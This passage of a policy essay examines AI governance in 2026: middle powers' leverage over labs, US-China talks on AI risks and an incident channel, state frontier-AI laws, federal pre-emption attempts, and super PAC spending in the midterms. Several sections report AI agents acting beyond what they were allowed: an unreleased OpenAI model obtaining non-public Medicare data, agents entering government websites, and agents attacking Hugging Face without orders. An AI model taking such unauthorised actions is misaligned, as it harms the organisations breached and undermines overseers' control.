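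Countries in the Gulf and Southeast Asia can offer electricity, land and money. Abu Dhabi's MGX fund has invested in OpenAI, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic. An investor can refuse to join the next funding round, but a popular lab can usually find another investor. A government that hosts data centres can delay permits or impose conditions. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI processors and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

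These countries also need American chips, and the November rule restricts their access. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now require an American licence, unless they are for an American company that meets reporting requirements. The United Arab Emirates faces a similar requirement, except for dealings that involve only companies Washington has already approved. Commerce Department officials can also propose import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion.

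Another part of the rule covers data centres anywhere in the world. Supplying them with advanced American chips requires a licence if they provide a Chinese company with more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that this can apply to chips a foreign operator has already installed, if it later rents them to Chinese customers. Host countries have computing power that Chinese AI companies want, since those companies cannot freely import the chips, but the United States has limited how much of it they may sell.

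### Australia questions OpenAI

Australia had no supply to withhold, but it had a grievance against OpenAI. On 18 June 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model obtained non-public statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September by email to a publicly listed address (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026)). OpenAI's agents had entered at least five federal and state government websites. The company said no personal health records had been accessed.

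A parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Chief executive Sam Altman declined to appear, and chief strategy officer Jason Kwon flew in to apologise. Kwon accepted that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not reported it, and promised to notify affected organisations immediately in future (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He also said the company would welcome mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which the Australian government was considering. Documents later tabled in parliament showed delays and worries within the government, and ministers now plan AI safety legislation for 2027 (Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026)).

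The hearing put a senior executive on the record and gave OpenAI a reason to keep its promises, but it is unclear how much it changed. OpenAI found the Australian breaches while reviewing its training incidents after the attack on Hugging Face, and by the time of the hearing it was telling more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It would probably have adopted some of the new procedures anyway. Australia also wants American AI companies to invest there, so it has a reason not to push them too far. Its response dealt with OpenAI's conduct and Australia's own laws, and there is no sign that it pressed the Trump administration to regulate the labs.

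### American retaliation over technology rules

Earlier research suggested that potential allies often keep quiet because they expect a great power to punish them. The United States has made such threats publicly over technology. In June 2026 Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on imports from EU countries that planned to tax digital services (Law360, *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*). On 23 July the EU fined Google €890 million under its competition rules for digital markets. The next day Trump announced a trade investigation, predicted "a substantial TARIFF" and said that Europe's fines on American companies would be reversed (Superville and Binkley 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*).

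The administration has been slower to follow through. In late November a Townhall columnist was still urging Trump to formally open the investigation (*Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans*, 2026). The tariffs proposed that month include up to 15 per cent on EU goods, but the official reason for them is excess manufacturing capacity. In September the Justice Department also backed a court challenge by Elon Musk's social media platform, X, to a €120 million EU fine, according to Boston 25 News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X*.

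Washington has also punished individuals. On 23 December 2025 the State Department barred five people from the United States for what it called efforts to coerce American platforms into censorship. They were Thierry Breton, formerly the EU's top technology regulator, and four campaigners against disinformation and online hate (Bahgat, 2025, *US bans ex-EU commissioner, others over social media rules*). Two of the campaigners lead HateAid, a German group with an official role in flagging illegal content to platforms, TRT World reported. The French and German governments condemned the bans as intimidation, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Sanctions Former EU Official, Others in Swipe at Europe* (2025).

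The dispute was about online speech, not AI, but the bans directly affected a transnational network. A campaigner who cannot enter the United States finds it harder to meet American allies and donors. Officials also lose some protection when they leave office, so regulators may now have to consider how enforcing the rules could affect them personally.

These penalties have not clearly worked. The EU fined Google seven months after the visa bans and kept questioning the AI labs after Trump's tariff threat. It did promise in a 2025 trade agreement not to make American technology companies pay European telecoms firms for using their networks, though members of the European Parliament have since considered allowing such fees. None of the threats or bans mentioned here was a response to the AI Act's safety rules. Questions about safety are a small burden on the labs, and several American states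 are investigating the same incidents, so Washington would find it awkward to call the EU's questions an attack on American business. It might react differently to a large fine or a ban on a model.

Washington can also withdraw American AI from foreign users. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic said the government had ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using its Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models, including those in the United States and its own foreign employees. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), officials feared that users could bypass safeguards against certain cyber uses, and the company disabled both models for everyone. The order was the first known use of American export controls against a particular AI model. Anthropic called it a misunderstanding and said it was working to restore access (NDTV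 Profit's *Explained* (2026)). The order was not retaliation, but a government whose hospitals or ministries rely on American models now has to consider that Washington could cut them off at short notice.

### Could middle powers act together?

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 call for countries other than the United States and China to combine their influence, though these countries have quite different levers.

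| Lever | Main holders | Who else it would hurt | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip machines and servicing | Netherlands, Japan | ASML, other suppliers and chipmakers worldwide | Against China, to slow its chipmaking, largely at American request |
| Chips and memory | Taiwan, South Korea | Their main exporters, and their security ties with Washington | Against Chinese companies, under American rules |
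| Market access | EU | European users and businesses | Information requests about safety and copyright |
| Data centre sites and capital | Gulf states, Malaysia and others | Local investment and access to American chips | Planned disclosure rules in Malaysia |
| Public inquiries | Australia | Its hopes of American investment | To get an explanation from OpenAI and faster warnings |

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines a middle power as a place that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or regulation gives it some leverage over how companies deploy models and what they must demonstrate. The definition does not mention supplies as a source of leverage. Because middle powers host no frontier developers, the landmine strategy is hard to copy. The countries that joined the Mine Ban Treaty had mines to give up,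 but if middle powers agreed among themselves to stop developing the most advanced models, the companies that build them would carry on.

The policy writer Anton Leicht goes further. According to the same paper, he thinks that using these countries' domestic rules to constrain frontier development was always marginal and has become counterproductive, and that their pursuit of technological sovereignty could leave them on a "permanent periphery". He has a point about constraint, since nothing in the European or Australian record shows a lab abandoning a model because of foreign rules. But rules can also make companies disclose information. The EU is asking about incidents that the companies might prefer to keep quiet, and OpenAI told Australia it would welcome mandatory reporting. "Counterproductive" seems too strong a word for such measures.

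Most of the joint proposals by governments rely on persuasion. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and several European NGOs, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders in an open letter to support it. Hungary wants external evaluators inside the labs. On 1 December its technology minister called for the EU to start an international agreement, and French and Estonian ministers also argued for international cooperation, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. As reported, none of these proposals would penalise Washington or Beijing for refusing. They could still be useful if the two governments want an agreement and need somebody else to draft or host it.

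A coalition of suppliers would have more leverage. Together, the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea could probably do enough damage to make either great power reconsider, so they might meet the condition for the target to yield. But both governments value AI very highly, and a supply cut would take months to slow labs that already own many chips.

The bigger problem is that allies may not be willing to press Washington. Each supplier would lose some of its best customers, and its voters might care more about jobs and defence than about a risk from future AI. Suppliers are harder to replace than the ten equal allies in the earlier example, so fewer could stay out and let the others act, but Washington would also know exactly whom to threaten. Taiwan is the most exposed, because it cannot easily replace American protection. The suppliers could reduce the risk to each of them by promising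 to share losses or answer tariffs together. That would probably need the EU, whose own members disagree about how far to confront Washington, and it would do little for Taiwan's security.

Smaller joint demands look more realistic. Australia, the EU and others could require the same incident reports and outside tests from every lab that sells in their markets. A company could then prepare one set of evidence for all of them, and Washington would have less reason to retaliate over paperwork than over a lost market. The open letter adds the condition that the EU build the capacity to check what companies report, because the most demanding rules currently depend on the companies' own declarations.

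*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives middle powers a smaller part. Its draft treaty puts the United States and China on an executive council that governs the agreement, and other states might join them if they have significant power or specific leverage over AI development. The paper argues that an agreement with fewer parties is quicker to adapt. The leverage criterion would give the Netherlands or Taiwan some claim to a seat, but only if the United States and China first agreed to negotiate.

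## Did international campaigns bring Washington and Beijing to talk about AI risks?

Any treaty on advanced AI would need the United States and China to negotiate with each other. They started talking about AI risks in 2026, after a year in which international campaigners had asked them for much more. The order of events suggests that the talks came mostly from the leaders' meetings and their officials' worries about security.

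### What the campaigns asked for

The Global Call for AI Red Lines appeared on 22 September 2025, as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. It asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for, and to have ways of enforcing the agreement. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including ten Nobel laureates. The call left the choice of red lines to governments, though its organisers suggested some, such as a ban on giving AI control of nuclear weapons.

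A month later the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at almost every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. More than 100,000 other people also signed. The statement set no deadline and did not specify which governments should act.

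In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies that cannot bind governments. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess the evidence on AI, and the other is a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with its first session planned for Geneva in July 2026.

The American response was hostile. Two days after the red lines call, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to control AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed.

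China voted for the panel and presents itself as a supporter of UN governance. It had itself proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. Supporting the panel required little of Beijing, since an advisory body puts no limits on Chinese laboratories. There is no public sign that either government endorsed the red lines call or the superintelligence statement. In early December 2026, weeks before the campaigners' deadline, nothing resembling a red lines agreement existed.

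### Three meetings and two accounts of each

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the Beijing meeting covers aircraft, farm goods, Iran and North Korea but does not mention AI. On 19 May a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said the leaders had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both countries were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing the technology.

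Officials did the preparatory work around other meetings. Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety* describes Kratsios meeting China's science minister, Yin Hejun, at a G20 gathering in North Carolina, where both countries signed a set of principles on emerging technologies. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held talks with Chinese officials focused on creating a channel for AI incidents. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the American side proposed an alert system for incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

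The governments announced the result on 25 and 26 September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American text, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) contains the Chinese text. The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting come from Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) and from interviews with Trump and Bessent.

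| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Nothing on AI in the fact sheet | The governments will hold a dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November; a channel for incidents; both sides will use the term "super intelligence" | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November; a channel for incidents |
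| Shenzhen, November | Humans will always take part in military decisions that use AI; "minimum guardrails", left undefined | Xi called for coordination against safety risks and said AI must always stay under human control |

The September texts differ only in what they call AI. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake, and the White House recorded that both countries had adopted his replacement. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference is trivial, but it shows that the White House may announce an agreement on something that Beijing does not mention.

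The most important claim from Shenzhen calls for caution. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Xi's remark about human control, as Xinhua reported it, is compatible with Bessent's account but does not mention the armed forces.

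Bessent also described the agreement in two ways in one interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", then that the technology should not be autonomous in "major military actions". A drone that chose its own target would break the first rule but perhaps not the second, and that difference would matter to armies developing such weapons.

Trump's statements leave the scope even less clear. He told Fox News that both leaders wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He told NBC that they favoured minimum guardrails but "didn't get into the definition", according to the news aggregator BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Yet in his speech at the same summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation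 as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted the two leaders' approaches.

Trump's positions are easier to reconcile if he objects mainly to rules that other countries help make. Kratsios had made the same point in September, when he welcomed dialogue but warned that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A deal between two governments gives Washington a veto over every word and leaves no role for the countries that voted for the UN panel.

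### What the agreements leave out

None of the published accounts includes limits on how powerful a model either country may build, how much computing power a company may use to train it, or when a company may release it, and none provides for inspections. The September texts do not define an incident, and Berkowitz points out that they do not specify what each side would have to tell the other.

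The nearest thing to a safety measure is the exchange of testing methods that Bessent described in a speech on 10 November. He said he expected the two governments to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That could be useful, particularly if one country's laboratories test less thoroughly than the other's. But nothing in the speech suggests that developers would have to keep a model off the market if it failed a test. Trump had said after the September summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

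The incident channel deals with a different problem from the one the campaigners raised. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, an expert proposal written before the governments agreed to create one, explains its purpose. If a compromised AI system attacked power grids in several countries, officials in Washington would need to reach technically competent counterparts in Beijing quickly, before either side mistook the attack for an act of war. A channel could prevent that mistake, which alone would make it worth having, but it would not make the attack any less likely.

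### The summer's incidents

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face is the most dramatic event that might have led to the talks. If it did, the decision to talk should have come after the attack, and officials should have cited it in private or in public.

The dates count against this explanation for the dialogue itself. In May, the leaders agreed to hold one, and the Hugging Face attack did not occur until 11 to 13 July. The Medicare breach in Australia was earlier, but OpenAI did not learn of it until August. On 21 July, one day after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the governments were planning talks before Xi's visit.

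The incident channel, however, may have been a response to AI incidents. The Foreign Ministry's statement in May mentioned only a dialogue. The channel appeared in September, after the public had learned over the summer that AI agents could attack companies without anyone ordering them to. That month, Xiao Qian, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that the growing number of incidents was a reason for the governments to talk. Bessent's emphasis on alerts also fits this explanation.

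Neither Bessent nor any Chinese official has publicly given the July attack as the reason for the channel, though, and they had other reasons. According to Logogram, Chinese experts were also worried about Mythos, the Anthropic model line whose hacking abilities had alarmed American officials. The incidents probably made an alert channel easier to justify and may have moved it up the agenda, but they cannot have started the process.

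### The laboratory chiefs

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to slow down. On 23 September, the day Xi's visit began, both men briefed the UN Security Council on the dangers of AI, the Associated Press reported.

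ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) places the September deal "after weeks of growing calls" for stricter rules. That order is correct, but the American side had proposed the alert system before Altman and Amodei spoke at the UN. Amodei's essay came about a week before that proposal, so it could have influenced the details. Preparations for the talks had been under way since at least July.

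The content of the September agreement is better evidence of the executives' influence than its date. If they had persuaded the White House, the agreement would probably show some trace of their main request, to control the pace of development. It contains nothing about pace, and Trump ruled out slowing down on the day Xi went home. In November Bessent argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The White House may have listened to the executives' warnings about danger, but it rejected slowing development.

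Their appeal also oddly resembled the boomerang pattern, because two Americans took a demand about American policy to an international body even though they had excellent access at home. The Security Council could only hear them, since the United States and China both have vetoes.

### Trade and the calendar of summits

There is much more evidence that bargaining between the two leaders led to the talks. Trump and Xi had scheduled four meetings in one year, and each needed results to announce. The Chinese list of the eight results from September puts the AI dialogue seventh, after a reciprocal tariff cut on $30 billion of goods and before the arrival of two giant pandas at the Atlanta zoo.

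The same people also handled both trade and AI. Bessent set up the AI dialogue with Vice Premier He Lifeng, his counterpart in the trade talks, according to Mint. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September that the two teams had discussed AI during their economic and trade consultations. This fits what Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* observes about earlier talks, in which China treated AI partly as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, as it had once treated climate change, while Washington treated it as a national security matter.

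To show that one side made a trade concession to get the AI dialogue, a historian would want something like the American records of Mondale's conversation with Videla, which mention the loan and the inspection together. No such document is public for 2026, and one may not be for decades. The available evidence shows that the trade talks provided the AI dialogue's negotiators, venue and deadlines, but not why AI was on the agenda. Officials' worries about cyberattacks and misuse explain that better.

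If AI was a bargaining chip, it achieved little. Washington's November chip rule took effect on the day the leaders met in Shenzhen. Mint reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, so the Treasury both led the talks on AI risks and tightened the controls meant to hold Chinese AI back. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes a consultant who considered farm trade much easier to advance than AI or chips. The two sides could agree to talk because neither had to give up anything in the competition to do so.

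The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and their trade truce is set to expire on 10 January 2027. They could still announce something on AI before the campaigners' deadline, but the trade timetable would be enough to explain the timing.

### The campaigns

There is no public record of an official citing the red lines call, of the governments adopting wording that first appeared in it, or of either government reversing its position after the call's signatories lobbied it. Any of these would be evidence that the campaigns mattered.

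The reported understanding on military decisions is the closest thing to a red line, but the idea predates the red lines call. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the September talks, describes this as the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. Groups opposed to autonomous weapons had also demanded human control for more than a decade before Shenzhen. If Bessent's account is right, the leaders extended the Lima principle beyond nuclear weapons, and those groups are more likely than the red lines call to have helped bring this about.

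The word "superintelligence" appears in both the 2025 statement and the name of the American dialogue, but this overlap is misleading as evidence of the campaign's influence. Trump uses the word as a more flattering name for all AI and wants the United States to lead in it, while the statement called for a ban on superintelligence. That demand has found more support in Congress, where Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, called in November for a ban on artificial superintelligence and an urgent pause in advanced AI development.

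The agreement looks more like the work of policy specialists than of international campaigns. Like Logogram, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommended a standing mechanism shortly before officials met. It modelled the mechanism on the two countries' military talks about safety at sea, and argued that such mechanisms last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some practical value. The governments chose something similar. It is unknown whether Bessent's staff read these proposals, and officials could have thought of an alert channel themselves, because Washington and Moscow have had a hotline since 1963.

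Campaigns can also work in ways that leave few traces. Years of open letters and unofficial meetings between Chinese and Western scientists may have persuaded officials in both capitals to take AI risks seriously. If someone on Bessent's or He's staff kept a private diary, as Chernyaev did, it could change the conclusion about 2026.

For now, the strongest evidence against a large effect is that the two governments had already held an official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, more than a year before the red lines call. According to the Asia Society, that channel did not survive the change of administration in Washington. The 2026 talks therefore resumed an interrupted process. Open letters about AI had preceded the Geneva meeting too, so the comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of the campaigns. It does show that the two governments could hold official talks on AI without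 a red lines campaign or a summer of rogue agents.

| Question | The campaigns and the 2026 talks |
|---|---|
| Were activists blocked at home? | In the United States they could lobby and publish freely but did not persuade the White House; in China independent campaigning was closed to them |
| Did an ally state take up the cause? | Most governments backed the UN panel, but none is known to have pressed Washington or Beijing to adopt the red lines or the ban |
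| Did the ally have leverage, and did it use it? | Chip suppliers and the EU had some, and did not use it for this purpose |
| Did the target change? | Both governments agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel, and reportedly to human involvement in military decisions; neither accepted limits on development |
| Would it have changed anyway? | Probably: they had talked in 2024, and agreed to talk again before the summer's incidents |

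## What have American advocates used in place of foreign allies?

Americans who want stricter rules for AI can lobby, sue, pay for campaign advertising and help write state laws. Sikkink's account predicts that people with this much access at home will keep foreign allies in reserve, as her insider-outsider coalition does. Calling on those allies could also provoke a nationalist backlash. Advocates have therefore relied on substitute routes, which are ways of influencing a great power without pressure from a foreign government. By December 2026 these routes had produced binding rules in several states and voluntary promises at the White House, but no federal safety law.

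### State legislatures

California, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, went first. In 2024 its legislature passed state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to test them for catastrophic risks and keep the ability to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Wiener then introduced SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

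California's SB 53 covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, which only very large training runs reach. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. All covered companies must publish a report with each new model and tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects certain employees who report dangers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far less than a large developer could owe under the EU's AI Act.

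New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires developers to publish safety plans, and it gives them 72 hours to report an incident. The bill the legislature first passed would have barred developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Hochul negotiated a final version closer to California's. Both states kept the disclosure duties but dropped the power to stop a release.

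Another California proposal, SB 813, as state senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have the state license independent private bodies to inspect and certify AI models. A certified developer would gain a defence against some lawsuits over harm. This would give companies a reason to submit to inspection, but it would also weaken the threat of lawsuits, which might otherwise make them careful.

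Other states have acted too. Illinois legislators took up SB 315, and Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI law, SB 5, although the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, had asked him to veto it. The CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

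The state laws have also influenced what companies ask for in Washington. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules that would write recent and pending state laws into national law. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) calls this "reverse federalism". A company that already has to prepare a safety plan for California loses little if every state requires the same one, and it is protected from any state that might require more.

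### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress can override state law by passing a statute, which is called pre-emption. The industry argues for it on the grounds that companies cannot easily follow 50 sets of rules. Matt Schruers, who leads the CCIA, points to online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do so. The CCIA estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Almost all of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which the group assumed and did not measure.

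The table draws on the CCIA article and on Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

| Date | Attempt | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year ban on state AI laws in a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | An executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and withholding some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones | The department sued over Colorado's law, which the state rewrote before any court ruled |
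| March 2026 | A White House request for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Congress has not passed one |
| June 2026 | A House draft with a three-year freeze on state laws | 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against it |
| July 2026 | A proposed Federal Trade Commission statement that federal rules can displace laws like Colorado's | Still a proposal in late November |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, a House bill barring new state duties on developers in three areas: risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | Its Democratic sponsor is rewriting it so that stronger state laws would survive |

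The June draft came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan then introduced the FRONTIER Act. In November Trahan released an outline that would change the act's ban on state rules to "floor preemption", under which federal law would replace only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by 1 December.

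Neither Congress nor any court has cancelled a state AI law, but the administration's pressure may have weakened two state measures. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a version based on notices to consumers. EPIC, a privacy group, said the change removed many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits do not fully explain the change, because Governor Jared Polis had been asking for revisions since he signed the original.

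Utah is the clearer case. Its HB 286, by the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and would have let whistleblowers sue. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it called "unfixable". A House committee backed the bill unanimously, but it died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the June primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5 and plans to reintroduce the bill.

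State officials who can ignore foreign protests have more reason to listen to a president of their own party, whose administration also distributes federal grants.

### Money in the midterms

Advocates also tried to change who sits in Congress. Two networks of super PACs, Leading the Future and Public First, fought over AI in the elections of 3 November 2026. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. The totals and results below come from NDTV Profit, which used Public First's own figure for that network's spending and reported before two of Leading the Future's races had been called.

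| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Stricter regulation | Light federal rules that override state laws |
| Best-known backers | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI president Greg Brockman |
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates who won | 10 of 17 (59 per cent) | 41 of 48 (85 per cent) |

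The writer Molly White, who tracks spending by AI super PACs, has a lower total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The larger totals may include spending she leaves out, such as advertising in governors' races.

Leading the Future's success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it mostly backed candidates who were going to win anyway. A group that supported 40 certain winners and lost all eight of its close races would have a success rate of 83 per cent, almost the same as Leading the Future's. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported five days before the vote that only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Spending on a safe seat can still buy access to the winner, but it does not guarantee agreement.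 Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then endorsed state AI regulation.

The networks' most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for a safe seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, almost a quarter of its spending in the cycle. Bores finished second. The race showed other legislators that sponsoring an AI law could attract millions of dollars in hostile advertising. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry network defeated an opponent without gaining a clear ally.

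Its largest spending in a competitive general election was in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points. Groups linked to it spent more than $4 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. Andrews had called her "Data Center Darline." Public First's co-founder Brad Carson called the election results a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation.

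That overstates what the results can prove, because Democrats won almost every close race. They will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the new Congress. Graham might well have lost even if data centres had not been an issue, and some of Public First's winners needed no help. Wiener will represent San Francisco, where any Democrat would have won. Manny Rutinel, a sponsor of Colorado's AI legislation, unseated a Republican, but so did many other Democrats. The swing to the Democrats also hurt Public First, which backs candidates from both parties. It spent $960,000 on Rhett Marques in an Alabama Republican primary (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*), and he lost to the Democratic incumbent in November.

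A better test would compare Democrats who campaigned on AI with Democrats in similar seats who did not. Without that comparison, the elections are good evidence that supporting regulation was safe in 2026, but only weak evidence that it won seats.

Public First's funding raises another difficulty. Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with the network, on condition that none of it goes to elections, and Amodei personally gave $1 million. The condition limits Anthropic's direct role, but its money can pay for advocacy between elections and free other donors' money for campaigns. In 2025 the White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the company and burden its rivals. The charge is less convincing because the laws that Public First defends also apply to Anthropic, and their thresholds exempt small companies.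 Still, a lab that sells frontier models is unlikely to fund a campaign to ban them, and advocates who want a halt have no comparable source of money.

### What voters were voting about

At the polls, opposition to AI was mostly opposition to data centres. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that voters chose to limit data centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot contests held on the same day as the midterms. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report that 23 per cent of voters in the NBC exit poll called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a major factor. Mills also quotes the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, who found that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" among the things that drove people's votes.

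The two polls probably differ because they asked different questions. A voter can call data centres a major factor while choosing the economy as the main one. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters but not the most important issue.

In an August survey of 1,000 adults, 28 per cent of those who opposed data centres mentioned the environment as a reason, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent utility bills, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Another 13 per cent expressed broad distrust of AI or the industry. Opponents leaned towards Democratic candidates even after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. The survey cannot show whether the opposition or the preference for Democrats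 came first, since some people may adopt the views of candidates they already like.

Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, described a more general complaint from voters, who "felt like the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control". Other voters worried about their jobs.

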